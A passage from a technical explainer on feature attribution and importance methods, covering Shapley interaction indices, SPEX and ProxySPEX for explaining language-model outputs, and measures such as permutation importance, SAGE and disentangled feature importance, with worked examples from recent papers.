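Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell whether X1 interacts with anything, whether its partner is X2 or X4, or what would happen if X1 or X2 changed. In the original model, X1's score of 1.5 matches neither its pure influence (0) nor its full influence (3). A SHAP dependence plot of many cases would show that X1 interacts with some other feature, but the explanation of a single prediction does not.

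The sign of a score can also be misleading. Fumagalli and colleagues explained how a language model trained on film reviews rated the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". On a scale from −1 to 1, the model gave it 0.81, compared with 0.54 when they masked every word. The word "but" had a negative pure influence, because it lowered the rating without the other words, and a positive partial influence, because it raised the rating together with "bad" or "enjoyable". A reader who saw only the partial score might conclude that the model treats "but" as praise. The difference comes from the interactions between words, as the scores for the pairs "bad" with "but" and "but" with "enjoyable" were strongly positive.

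### Separate scores for interactions

Several indices provide such scores. The oldest is the Shapley interaction index, which gives every set S the value

I(S) = the sum of f_T / (|T| − |S| + 1) over all sets T that contain the whole of S

For a single feature, this is the Shapley value. But the values for sets of different sizes overlap. In the four-feature model, the pair X1 and X2 gets 3·x1·x2, and each of the two features also gets 1.5·x1·x2, so the interaction is counted twice.

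Three newer indices avoid this by making all their scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. The user chooses a maximum order k, the size of the largest set of features that gets its own score.

- n-Shapley values keep the Shapley interaction index for sets of size k and correct the scores of smaller sets. With k = 2, a feature's own score is its Shapley value minus half of each pair score that involves it.
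- The Shapley-Taylor index gives each set smaller than k its pure component, and divides every larger component equally among its subsets of size k.
- Faith-SHAP chooses the scores whose sums come closest to the masked predictions, using a weighted least-squares fit.

All three reduce to the Shapley value when k = 1 and return the complete list of components when k equals the number of features. The four-feature model has no interaction among more than two features, so k = 2 is enough for all three to return 0, 0, x3 and 2·x4 for the features and 3·x1·x2 for the pair.

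The indices disagree when the model contains interactions larger than k. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, collect formulas for several of them. With k = 2, a component worth 1 contributes the following amounts:

| Index | Three features: to each feature | Three features: to each pair | Four features: to each feature | Four features: to each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-Shapley values | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/3 |
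| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Faith-SHAP | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/5 | 3/10 |

Two of the indices give single features a negative share of an interaction that raises the prediction, because the shares given to pairs add up to more than the whole interaction. A feature's own score is therefore not its main effect, though software may label it that way. In Shapley-Taylor, single-feature scores are the main effects, but pair scores still include parts of larger interactions.

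A higher k reduces the mixing but makes the explanation longer. Ten features need 10 scores with k = 1, 55 with k = 2 and 1,023 with k = 10. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) shows both extremes for one predicted day of bicycle rentals, a dry, calm winter Saturday that was fairly warm for the season. SHAP gave winter and humidity positive scores and temperature a negative one. These scores are hard to make sense of without the interactions. The n-Shapley values for all subsets included 751 non-zero numbers.

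Their alternative, iSHAP, divides the features into groups and gives each group one score. It first tests every pair of features for an interaction, averaging over random choices of which other features to mask. Only features connected by a chain of such interactions can share a group. iSHAP then looks for the grouping in which the groups' separate masked predictions add up most closely to the full prediction, with a penalty for every pair of features inside a group. Finally, it computes Shapley values, treating each group as a single feature. For the winter Saturday, it put season, humidity and temperature in one group and weekday and wind speed in another.

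iSHAP's result is short enough to read, but each feature can belong to only one group. If temperature interacts separately with humidity and with the weekday, iSHAP has to put all three in one group or ignore one of the interactions. It can also miss a pair whose interaction averages to zero over the random choices.

### Labels for how a feature acts

Even a separate interaction score doesn't show how the other features change a feature's effect. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, demonstrates this with two logical rules, which we can restate as two lenders. The first approves anyone with a high income or collateral, and the second requires both. Half of all applicants have a high income, half have collateral, and the two are independent. The first lender's applicant has both, while the second lender's has a high income but no collateral. The table shows the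 probability of approval when we keep only some of the applicant's features:

| Lender and applicant | Neither kept | Income kept | Collateral kept | Both kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough; has both | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both required; has only income | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In both rows, the interaction is −0.25 and the Shapley value of income is 0.125. But the first applicant doesn't need income because they have collateral, while income doesn't help the second because they have no collateral.

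Oh's taxonomy separates the two cases with three quantities. The standalone effect of a feature is its pure influence, and its in-context effect is its full influence, both with marginal masking by default. The third quantity is the effect of the remaining features, meaning the change from restoring all of them while the feature itself stays masked. For income, the first two are 0.25 and 0 with both lenders, but the third is 0.25 with the first lender and −0.25 with the second. The taxonomy has six labels:

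| Label | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Both effects of the feature are negligible | A feature the model never uses |
| Standalone | The two effects are nearly equal | X4 in the four-feature model |
| Amplified | The in-context effect is larger | Size, for a big house in a good location (55 and 70) |
| Redundant | The in-context effect is smaller, and the other features make up at least half of the loss | Income, first lender |
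| Gated | The in-context effect is smaller, and the other features do not make up for it | Income, second lender |
| Reversed | The two effects have opposite signs | x1 in 2·x1 − 3·x1·x2, when both range from 0 to 1 and x2 is near 1 |

Oh tested the labels on random forests, XGBoost models and neural networks trained on functions with known logic. The taxonomy identified 74 percent of the redundant cases and 76 percent of the gated ones. The sign and size of Shapley interaction values could not separate these two labels. But when Oh applied nearly the same rules to Shapley scores, with the total score of the other features as the third quantity, overall accuracy was 88 to 91 percent, slightly higher than the original version's 86 to 88 percent. The improvement over sign and size alone therefore comes from using information about the other features, which existing Shapley software can supply.

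The labels depend on a threshold for what counts as negligible. With a threshold of 10 percent of the standard deviation of the predictions, the labels for the trained models matched those for the true function in 95 percent of cases. At 1 percent, agreement fell to 60 to 70 percent, because trained models contain many small, spurious interactions.

On four real datasets, Oh compared pairs of features with nearly equal SHAP scores, leaving out inactive features and using only labels that were stable under resampling. Depending on the dataset, 45 to 57 percent of the pairs had different labels. For example, alcohol had scores of 0.170 and 0.175 in two wines but was labeled standalone in the first and amplified in the second.

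In a model of medical insurance charges, smoking had a large standalone effect. The context added about $7,200 to that effect on average for smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more, and subtracted about $8,800 for smokers below 30. The first figure comes from only seven people, and both describe the model, not the causes of medical costs.

In this taxonomy, "redundant" also means something narrower than overlap in the data. When two features were near-copies of each other, the XGBoost models relied mainly on one, and the taxonomy labelled the other inactive in 72 percent of cases.

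### A few interactions among a thousand inputs

Pure and full influence each require only two masked predictions, but an exact Shapley value requires one for every possible mask, or about 10³⁰ for a text of 100 words. Faster exact methods exist for tree ensembles. For other models, a common approximation is KernelSHAP, which runs the model on a sample of masks and estimates the Shapley values by weighted regression. The regression gives the most weight to masks that keep very few or nearly all of the features.

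Sampling helps less with interactions, because most indices still assign a score to every set of features up to the maximum order. A text of 100 words has about 79 million sets of one to five words. SPEX avoids listing them by assuming that only a few sets matter and that those sets are small.

SPEX explains one output of a language model, such as the rating of a review. It masks words or sentences by replacing them with a placeholder, and produces a formula that predicts the output for any choice of masked inputs. Each term in the formula has a coefficient for a set of inputs, which is added if an even number of those inputs remain unmasked and subtracted if the number is odd. This is a Fourier transform, and its coefficients convert directly into components, Shapley values or the indices above. Kang and colleagues prefer it to computing components from the outputs, because that requires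 repeated subtractions, which can magnify small errors in the outputs.

The algorithm borrows its search method from digital communication:

1. Run the model on a designed collection of 256 masks and compute 256 totals from the outputs. Each total is the sum of the coefficients of many different sets. Since few coefficients are large, many totals contain only one large coefficient.
2. Repeat this with shifted masks. Each shift switches certain inputs from masked to kept or the reverse, which flips the sign of a coefficient if its set contains an odd number of those inputs. The pattern of signs over all the shifts identifies the set.
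3. Decode the pattern. Small coefficients in the same total make some of the signs wrong, so the shifts follow an error-correcting code, and a standard decoder can recover the set despite the errors.
4. Subtract the coefficient from every total that includes it. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its total, so repeat the decoding until it finds nothing new.

SPEX uses three such collections of masks. It needs about 31,000 model runs for 100 inputs and 43,000 for 1,000, so the number of runs grows slowly with the number of inputs. For 14 inputs or fewer, trying every mask would take fewer runs.

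Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews with DistilBERT, a small language model, and on 200 question-answering examples with a Llama model of three billion parameters. Half of those examples came from HotpotQA, where the answer requires combining sentences from several Wikipedia articles, and half from DROP, where it requires steps such as counting or sorting. They measured faithfulness as R², the share of the variation in the model's output that an explanation predicts over 10,000 random masks:

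| Dataset and number of inputs | SPEX | LIME | SHAP | Faith-SHAP, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.82 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 | too slow |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | too slow |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 | too slow |
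| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 | too slow |

SPEX outperforms LIME, which scores each input separately, by a smaller margin on long inputs. For reviews of more than 1,024 words, SPEX used about 82 terms on average, far fewer than one per word.

A negative R² means that the explanation predicts worse than a constant would. For SHAP, this is partly because of the test, which randomly removes about half of the words. Shapley values have to add up to the output for the complete text, but their definition doesn't require them to be accurate for such masked texts. Estimation error probably lowers R² further in long reviews. The test also relies on extrapolation, because people don't write reviews with half the words missing, so a high R² may not carry over to small edits of the original.

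In one case study, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini an altered version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is rolling away from the five people. The model was wrong 92 percent of the time, rejecting the statement that one should not pull the lever. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle. This is plausible because those words typically appear together in the original, but they did not test it.

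Running a large model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of compute. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of runs by assuming that interactions among many inputs come with interactions among fewer of the same inputs. In a film-review task and an image-captioning task, they took the sets of inputs with the largest coefficients and removed one input at a time. More than 80 percent of the resulting smaller sets also had large coefficients.

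Part of this pattern comes from the Fourier transform itself. An output that appears only when three words are all present is a single component, but the transform spreads it equally over all subsets of those words. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence about language models than it seems, though it is just as useful for the search. Because of this spreading, ProxySPEX also does not need main effects in the data. In the four-feature model, X1 and X2 have no main effects, but when both equal 1, replacing either with its mean removes the whole interaction, so both stand out.

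ProxySPEX runs the language model on randomly masked inputs and trains boosted trees to predict the output from the mask. Trees handle this kind of structure well because they build interactions one split at a time. ProxySPEX then computes the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. In two tasks, about 200 coefficients preserved the accuracy of the full set.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on the same three kinds of text as before, with up to 512 inputs, and on image captions, where the inputs are 60 to 85 words and image patches. ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs. The saving in time was smaller, about threefold for the reviews and fivefold for the captions, because training the trees also takes time. ProxySPEX was also 15 to 25 percent more faithful than a lasso that scored each input separately.

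The ProxySPEX paper also applies the method to a model's internal parts, treating 96 attention heads, the units that combine information from different words, as the features and accuracy on history questions as the output. With some heads removed, the model answered more test questions correctly when the heads were chosen with ProxySPEX than when they were chosen with the lasso.

The trees worked less well on an artificial function with ten Fourier terms of five features each and no smaller terms. In such a function, masking one feature has no effect on average, so the trees have no useful first split. When the trees predict the language model's output poorly, the interactions they show may not exist in the model, so one should check the trees' accuracy on new masks before reading the explanation.

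## Measuring how much a feature matters

A feature can determine a model's predictions without making them more accurate. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, give the example of a badly overfitted model that predicts an outcome Y with f = x1, where X1 and Y are independent and both are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The average absolute SHAP value of X1 is 0.80. But the mean squared error is 2 whether or not we shuffle X1, and it would fall to 1 if the model always predicted 0.

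A relevance score can measure a feature's influence on a model's predictions or on their accuracy. Only the influence on accuracy requires data on actual outcomes. An auditor who wants to know what drives a bank's decisions needs the influence on predictions, while a hospital deciding which blood tests to keep paying for needs the influence on accuracy.

### Influence on the predictions

Four measures are common:

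- Spread of partial dependence: the standard deviation of PD_j(X_j), the height of the effect curve over the data. It leaves out interactions.
- Total Sobol index: E[Var(f(X) | X_rest)], the variance that remains in the predictions when we know every other feature. It counts interactions in full. With independent features, it equals the sum of component variances given earlier.
- Shapley effect: the Shapley value of feature j when each set S of features is worth Var(E[f(X) | X_S]). It divides interactions equally.
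- Mean absolute SHAP: E|φ_j(X)|, the average size of the feature's SHAP value φ_j, ignoring its sign. It also divides interactions equally.

In the four-feature model, f = 3·X1·X2 + X3 + 2·X4, the partial dependence curves for X1 and X2 are flat, the curve for X3 is x3, and the curve for X4 is 2·x4. The spreads of these curves are 0, 0, 1 and 2·√2 ≈ 2.83, the last because X4 has a variance of 2.

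With marginal masking, X1 and X2 each have a SHAP value of 1.5·x1·x2. The average absolute value of a standard normal variable is 0.80, so each scores 1.5·0.80 = 1.20. X3 scores 1. X4 scores 2.33 because its average absolute value is 1.17 and the model doubles it.

Mean absolute SHAP averages the absolute sizes of a feature's contributions, while the Sobol index and the Shapley effect use squares, so they can rank two features in opposite orders. Suppose one feature shifts the prediction by 10 in one case out of a hundred and otherwise does nothing, while another always shifts it by 0.5. The average sizes are 0.1 and 0.5, but the average squares are 1 and 0.25.

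The mean absolute SHAP values also do not add up to a meaningful total, so dividing each by their sum does not give its share of a meaningful quantity. Delbianco and Tohmé (2026), in *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution*, compare the resulting percentages with shares of the variance of the predictions. They define the worth of a set of features as the variance of the model's predictions when only those features vary and the others stay at a baseline. They then look for ways to divide the total variance among the features so that every set receives at least its own worth.

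In the four-feature model with a baseline of 0 for every feature, X3 is worth 1, X4 is worth 8 and the two together are worth 13. The extra 4 comes from their correlation, and nothing in the model determines how to divide it. X3's share can therefore be anything from 1 to 5, and X4's anything from 8 to 12. Their Shapley values are the midpoints, 3 and 10. X1 and X2 are worth nothing separately and 9 together, so the share of each can be anything from 0 to 9.

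In a price model for mobile phones, mean absolute SHAP percentages gave ratings, storage and battery less credit than the share of the variance those three features produced by themselves. In a boosted tree model that forecasts retail orders, no division of the variance could give every group of features at least the share it produced by itself. The division that kept the largest shortfalls as small as possible differed from the Shapley value by up to 19 percent of the variance for a single feature. This comparison helps check how arbitrary a ranking is, but it has the weaknesses of baseline masking.

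### Influence on accuracy

Measures of relevance to accuracy compare the model's loss, L, with and without the information in a feature:

- Permutation importance: E[L(Y, f(X̃_j, X_rest))] − E[L(Y, f(X))], where X̃_j is a shuffled value of feature j.
- Conditional importance: the same formula, but with X̃_j drawn from the values that fit the row's other features.
- Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO): E[L(Y, f_−j(X_rest))] − E[L(Y, f(X))], where f_−j is a new model that the same algorithm trains without feature j.
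- SAGE (Shapley additive global importance): the Shapley value when each set S is worth E[L(Y, F_∅)] − E[L(Y, F_S(X_S))], where F_S is the masked prediction and F_∅ is the average prediction.

SAGE divides interactions equally and the other three count them in full.

Suppose the four-feature model is correct, so that Y = f(X) plus random noise, and the loss is squared error. The noise adds the same amount to the loss with and without permutation, so it cancels in the difference. Permutation importance therefore equals the average squared change in the prediction, E[(f(X̃_j, X_rest) − f(X))²].

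Shuffling X1 replaces it with an independent value X1′ from the same distribution. The prediction changes by 3·X2·(X1′ − X1), so the importance is

9 · E[X2²] · E[(X1′ − X1)²] = 9 · 1 · 2 = 18

The last factor is 2 because the variances of the old and the new value add up. Shuffling X2 also gives 18, shuffling X3 gives 2, and shuffling X4 gives 4·(2 + 2) = 16.

For the conditional importance of X3, the new value X3′ has to fit x4. Given X4 = x4, X3 is 1 or −1 with a mean of tanh(x4) and a variance of 1 − tanh²(x4). Two independent draws from this distribution differ by a squared distance of twice its variance, on average. The importance is therefore

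2 · E[1 − tanh²(X4)] ≈ 2 · 0.45 = 0.9

For instance, if x4 is 3, X3 is almost certainly 1, so a new draw almost never changes it. The conditional importance of X4 is 4·2·1 = 8, because the variance of X4 is 2 overall but only 1 once we know X3. X1 and X2 keep their scores of 18, since the other features carry no information about them.

Refitting gives half of these figures. The best model without X3 replaces x3 in the formula with its expected value, tanh(x4), and the error grows by the variance, 0.45. Conditional importance uses a random draw instead of the expected value, which adds the same variance again. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, prove that this factor of two holds for any best possible model under squared error, and that the refitting score is then the total Sobol index. SAGE with conditional masking likewise equals the Shapley effect, so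 these measures of accuracy and of prediction agree for a correct model but differ for one that has fitted noise.

| Measure | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of partial dependence | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.83 | Left out |
| Mean absolute SHAP, marginal | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1 | 2.33 | Divided equally |
| Shapley effect | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 8.3 | Divided equally |
| SAGE, marginal | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 10 | Divided equally |
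| Permutation importance | 18 | 18 | 2 | 16 | In full |
| Conditional importance | 18 | 18 | 0.9 | 8 | In full |
| Refitting, total Sobol index | 9 | 9 | 0.45 | 4 | In full |

X4 ranks first when a measure leaves out the interaction between X1 and X2 or divides it between them. The interaction accounts for 9 of the total variance of 22, so counting it in full for both X1 and X2 puts them first, ahead of X4, which has only its own effect.

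The Shapley effect of X3 is slightly larger than that of X1 because X3 is correlated with X4 and gets credit for part of X4's influence. X3 alone accounts for a variance of 9, but adds only 0.45 once we know X4. The Shapley effect is the average of these two values, 4.7, while refitting uses only the 0.45.

The measures also differ in units. Permutation importance is on a squared scale, so it exaggerates the differences between features. X4 scores 2.83 times as high as X3 by the spread of partial dependence and 8 times as high by permutation importance, although both measures describe the same two straight lines.

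### Shuffling features that belong together

Permutation importance takes little compute, since it needs only one trained model and no estimate of how the features depend on each other. But shuffling one of two correlated features creates rows that could not occur, and the score depends on the model's predictions for those rows.

Ewald and colleagues give an extreme example in which X2 is an exact copy of X1, the outcome Y is independent of both, and the model predicts x1 − x2. All three variables have a variance of 1. The model predicts 0 on every real row, which is the best possible prediction, and its mean squared error is 1. Shuffling X1 breaks the match with X2, so the prediction becomes the difference between two unrelated values and the error rises to 3. X1 therefore has a permutation importance of 2, although it does not affect the prediction for any real row.

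The same thing happened in their simulation with 10,000 rows. Two of the five features were near-copies of each other and unrelated to the outcome. A linear model with interaction terms learned the expression 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2, which is practically zero on real data. The model's test error was 0.0103, but shuffling either feature adds about 0.26 through this expression alone. The model would appear to rely on two useless features. A random forest trained on the same data did not have this problem.

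Extrapolation does no harm in the four-feature model because the formula remains correct for impossible rows, but a fitted model may be wrong on such rows.

Conditional importance avoids such rows, provided the replacement values fit. In practice, one has to estimate their distribution. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) presents a package for the programming language R that offers several ways to do this. One assumes normal distributions, which is fast but only works for numerical features. Another uses adversarial random forests, which also handle categories but take longer.

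### Two copies, two low scores

The other features in Ewald and colleagues' simulation show the opposite problem. The outcome is X4 + X5 + X4·X5 plus a little noise, and X3 is a near-copy of X4 that the formula does not use. X4 equals X3 plus an error with a standard deviation of about 0.1. From the formula, we can compute the scores of an ideal model:

| Removed | Permutation importance | Refitting |
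|---|---|---|
| X3 | 0 | 0 |
| X4 | 4.04 | 0.02 |
| X5 | 4.02 | 2.01 |
| X3 and X4 together | 4.04 | 2.02 |

Shuffling gives X4 and X5 equal relevance, while refitting gives X5 a hundred times the relevance of X4. Refitting without X4 worsens performance almost not at all, because the model can use X3 instead. Ewald and colleagues write that X5 is the only feature associated with the outcome once all the others are known. Technically, X4 is too, but its conditional score is so small that it is easy to mistake for zero.

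For two exact copies, both conditional scores are zero, whatever their weights in the model. This is correct for the hospital, which can drop either of two equivalent blood tests, but reading the two zeros as permission to drop both would be a serious mistake. Scoring the pair as a group prevents this, because removing X3 and X4 together gives a score of 2.02. Burk and colleagues' package can shuffle, redraw or leave out whole groups, but the user must specify the groups.

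Low scores are also misleading if the aim is to identify which measurements carry the information a model uses. A geneticist with fifty genes from one pathway might find that each scores near zero, even though the pathway determines the outcome.

### Giving shared information back to the features

Du and colleagues propose a different score for this purpose. Disentangled feature importance (DFI) first translates the features into independent hidden ones, measures relevance there, and then passes it back to the original features. The steps are:

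1. Match the distribution of the features X to a set of independent standard normal variables Z, moving each case as little as possible. This is an optimal transport problem. A small penalty makes the solution unique and quicker to compute.
2. Compute the total Sobol index of each hidden variable, E[Var(η(Z) | Z_−j)], where η(z) is the expected outcome at Z = z and Z_−j stands for all the hidden variables except Z_j. Since the hidden variables are independent, there are no duplicates to suppress the scores.
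3. Give each original feature a part of every hidden variable's variance, weighted by the square of how strongly the feature responds to that variable.

Their first simulation used Y = 5·X1 plus noise with ten normal features, two of which, X1 and X2, had a correlation of 0.8. X2 has no effect of its own. For normal features, the translation is linear:

X1 = 0.894·Z1 + 0.447·Z2
X2 = 0.447·Z1 + 0.894·Z2

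The predictions have a variance of 25, of which Z1 accounts for 20 and Z2 for 5. The squared weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so X1 receives 0.8·20 + 0.2·5 = 17 and X2 receives 0.2·20 + 0.8·5 = 8. Refitting gives X1 9 and X2 0, which leaves most of the variance unassigned. With 2,000 rows and a random forest as the model, the estimates agreed with this calculation, and X1 scored at least 16.

The Shapley effects here are also exactly 17 and 8. X1 alone accounts for 25 and X2 alone for 16, and the Shapley effects average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. So in this test, DFI improves on refitting, but its only advantage over the older Shapley method is speed. It was much faster than sampled Shapley values because it doesn't have to train a model for each set of features.

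In another simulation, with Y = 5·cos(X1) + 5·cos(X2) plus noise, Du and colleagues report that Shapley values fell well short of the true variance, while DFI stayed close to it. Shapley values add up to the whole variance by definition, so the shortfall must come from estimating them with random forests and 100 samples. A better approximation might fix it.

DFI scores can add up to more than the variance of the model's output when a correlated feature has a curved effect. If the model is X1² and X1 has the same correlation of 0.8 with X2, squaring the first equation produces a term in Z1·Z2. This term is an interaction between the hidden variables, although the model has none between its features, and DFI counts it twice. The scores are 1.68 for X1 and 0.96 for X2, a total of 2.64, while the variance is 2.

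The scores also depend on the translation. For two identical features, Du and colleagues let one hidden variable stand for both, which gives each feature the full variance. The translation for normally distributed features instead gives each of them half as their correlation approaches 1. Du and colleagues acknowledge that DFI is a family of measures and say that users should report their settings.

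One application of DFI used data on 611 HIV viruses with 832 features in 14 groups, where the outcome was resistance to the antibody VRC01. The three highest-scoring groups described the antibody's binding site, positions that vary together with it, and nearby sugar attachments. The first two overlap biologically, so refitting could have treated each as redundant. An earlier analysis with a different measure had also found these kinds of features to be central. This agreement supports the biological findings, but it does not test how well DFI divides credit among the groups. The translation is also hard to estimate because there are more features than viruses.

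DFI gives X2 a positive score in the first simulation, although the outcome does not depend on X2 once we know X1. This is intended, and Du and colleagues warn against using the scores to select features. DFI suits someone who wants to know where predictive information appears in the data, but not an auditor checking whether a model uses a particular input.

### How far to trust a score

In the four-feature model with 100 test rows, the permutation importance of X1 has a standard error of about 2.5, even if the outcome has no noise and we average over many shuffles. The true scores of X1 and X4 differ by only 2, so another test set could easily reverse their order.

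This calculation covers only variation over test data. Burk and colleagues distinguish three targets, and each adds a source of variation:

| Target | Question | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Model | How much does this trained model rely on the feature? | Test rows and random shuffles |
| Learner | How much do models from this algorithm rely on it, at this sample size? | Training rows as well |
| Data-generating process | How much does the best possible prediction rely on it? | The choice of algorithm as well |

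For a single model, each test row gives one difference in loss, and an ordinary statistical test on these differences is enough. The conditional predictive impact (CPI) test, by David Watson and Marvin Wright, applies such a test to conditional importance. It replaces a feature with a knockoff, an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no information about the outcome beyond what those features provide.

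Burk and colleagues demonstrate the knockoff test on 5,000 simulated rows with the outcome 2·x1 + x3 plus noise. The feature x2 has a correlation of 0.8 with x1 but is not in the formula, and x4 is pure noise. Shuffling x2 raised the error of a random forest by 0.15, because the forest had used x2 as a partial substitute for x1. The knockoff test gave x2 a score of 0.004, with a p-value of 0.11. The p-value for x4 was 0.40, and both x1 and x3 were clearly significant.

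At the learner level, one trains several models on random subsets of the data and computes the score for each. The usual standard error is then too small, because the subsets overlap and the models resemble each other. The package uses a correction by Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio. For K subsets and a variance of s² between the scores, it replaces s²/K with

s² · (1/K + n_test/n_train)

where n_test and n_train are the numbers of test and training rows. With ten subsets that each train on two thirds of the rows, the interval becomes about 2.4 times as wide. Burk and colleagues describe the resulting coverage as improved but still imperfect, and note that most of the evidence concerns permutation importance.

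In the XGBoost example, x2 scored 0.001, measured as a drop in R², and its corrected interval of 0.0005 to 0.0017 still excluded zero. XGBoost may well use x2 a little on data like these, which is what a learner-level score measures, so the result need not be a false positive. A claim about the process that generated the data needs a learner close to the best possible one, which in practice means tuning many algorithms or combining them.

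The output for refitting needs more caution. The package tests the loss differences with a Wilcoxon test, following a 2018 proposal by Jing Lei and colleagues. In the published example, all four estimates lie outside their own confidence intervals. For x1, the estimate is 0.75 and the interval runs from 1.05 to 1.29. This is probably because the loss differences are strongly skewed and the estimate and the interval summarize them differently. Neither is the average increase in error, which would be 1.44 for ideal models.

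In the same table, x2 and x4 have p-values below one in ten million, although neither is in the formula. One plausible cause is the forest's default number of features to consider at each split, which is the square root of the total, rounded down. The forest considers two features when there are four, but only one when there are three. Leaving out any feature, even pure noise, therefore makes the refitted forest cruder. The test correctly detects that the two forests differ in accuracy, but the difference may be unrelated to the information in the feature.

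The package can also adjust its p-values for testing many features, but only the Bonferroni method adjusts the confidence intervals too. For SAGE, it offers the corrected intervals described above, although Burk and colleagues call these intervals experimental for measures other than permutation importance. It omits the intervals that the inventors of SAGE proposed because it is unclear how often they contain the true value.

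Variation over learning algorithms is harder to express as a standard error. Model class reliance, which Fisher and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead gives a feature's lowest and highest importance across all well-performing models of a given class. When two features are near-duplicates, this range can be wide for each, since one good model may use only the first and another only the second.

### Confidence intervals without a second data set

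Refitting normally requires holding back test data, which leaves less for training. *LOCO-AdaMP* (Cheng and Zheng, 2026) avoids this with an ensemble of thousands of small models. Each model trains on a random selection of rows and features, called a minipatch, and the ensemble averages the models' predictions.

Every row is missing from many minipatches, so averaging the models trained without row i gives an out-of-sample prediction for that row. Averaging the models trained on neither row i nor feature j gives the prediction without the feature. The difference between the losses of these two predictions is one observation of the refitting score. The mean and standard deviation of these differences over all rows give a confidence interval, with no held-out data or further training.

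An earlier method of this kind chose features uniformly, so if only a few of many features matter, most of the small models contain little useful information. Cheng and Zheng train in rounds and choose features in each round with probabilities that depend on their scores in the previous round. Their simulations with 200 rows had 50 or 500 features, of which five mattered. With 50 features, each small model was trained on 69 rows and about 15 features, and the last of five rounds had 10,000 models. The ensemble always predicted better than the ensembles from the other two refitting methods, and often better than the same learning algorithm trained on all the data.

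The 90 percent intervals contained the true score about 90 percent of the time in most settings and somewhat less often in a few. Cheng and Zheng attribute the shortfall to their approximation of the true score from 10,000 test rows, and correcting for this approximation removed nearly all of the shortfall. In one setting, the weakest useful feature had a correlation of 0.9 with a noise feature. The new intervals for the useful feature often lay above zero, while those of the other methods included zero.

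The methods are not quite comparable because each explains a different model. Adaptive sampling also reinforces low scores, since a feature with a low score appears in fewer small models and so contributes less to the next ensemble.

The comparison model without feature j also differs from a complete refit, because it keeps the sampling probabilities from rounds in which j was available. If j has a near-duplicate that the ensemble rarely sampled, a complete refit would probably have sampled the duplicate more often and lost less accuracy. Cheng and Zheng argue that their choice is better for explaining the ensemble they trained. It is less suitable for deciding whether to stop collecting a feature. The intervals also apply only to ensembles built this way, so an auditor with an existing XGBoost model still needs held-out data.

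## What a score of zero shows

A feature can score zero on one measure of relevance and still be essential by another. An example is the four-feature model f = 3·X1·X2 + X3 + 2·X4, when the outcome Y is the prediction plus random noise. X1 is as likely to be negative as positive, so 3·X1·X2 has the same distribution whether X2 is 1 or −1. X2 is therefore independent of Y. A test that compares each feature with the outcome would discard X2, even though leaving it out raises the best model's mean squared error by 9.

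### Five meanings of "irrelevant"

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes five claims that people make when they call a feature irrelevant. The last column of the table gives a case where the row's claim is true of a feature but the next row's claim is false. For the last row, the next claim is the one in the first row.

| Claim about feature j | Formula | Case that separates it from the next claim |
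|---|---|---|
| The function ignores it | f(x) = g(x_rest) for every x | X2, if f = x1, Y = X1 and X2 is a noisy copy of X1 |
| It is independent of the outcome | P(Y given X_j) = P(Y) | X2 in the four-feature model |
| It adds nothing given the other features | P(Y given X) = P(Y given X_rest) | X2, if X2 = X1², Y = X1² and the model must be linear |
| Dropping it costs no accuracy | R*_rest = R* | X1, if X1 causes X2 and only X2 causes Y |
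| Intervening on it changes nothing | P(Y given do(X_j = a)) is the same for every a | A symptom that a model uses to predict a disease |

Here R* is the lowest expected error that a given kind of model can reach, and R*_rest is the lowest it can reach without feature j. The notation do(X_j = a) means that someone sets the feature to a, as in an experiment, instead of observing that it equals a.

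In the third row, let X1 be spread evenly between −1 and 1. X1 determines Y, so X2 adds no information. But a linear model cannot square X1, and without X2 its best prediction is the constant 1/3, with a mean squared error of about 0.09. A feature can also add information without reducing the error. If Y is normal with mean X1 and variance X2, dropping X2 does not increase the mean squared error, because the best prediction is X1 either way, but X2 still adds information about how far Y is likely to be from that prediction.

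The causal formula compares distributions, so it can miss effects on individuals. In the four-feature model, switching X2 from 1 to −1 changes each individual outcome by 6 times the absolute value of x1 but leaves the distribution of Y unchanged. Raskutti and colleagues list similar features in one of their simulations as causally relevant, which is consistent with the effect on individuals but not with their own formula.

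The same distinctions separate several definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires a model's predictions to be independent of a protected attribute such as sex. Equalized odds requires this independence only among people with the same true outcome. Counterfactual fairness requires that intervening on the attribute would not change the predictions. Deleting the attribute from the model's inputs guarantees none of these, since other features may carry the same information.

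### When the claims agree

Raskutti and colleagues prove that some of the claims coincide under certain conditions:

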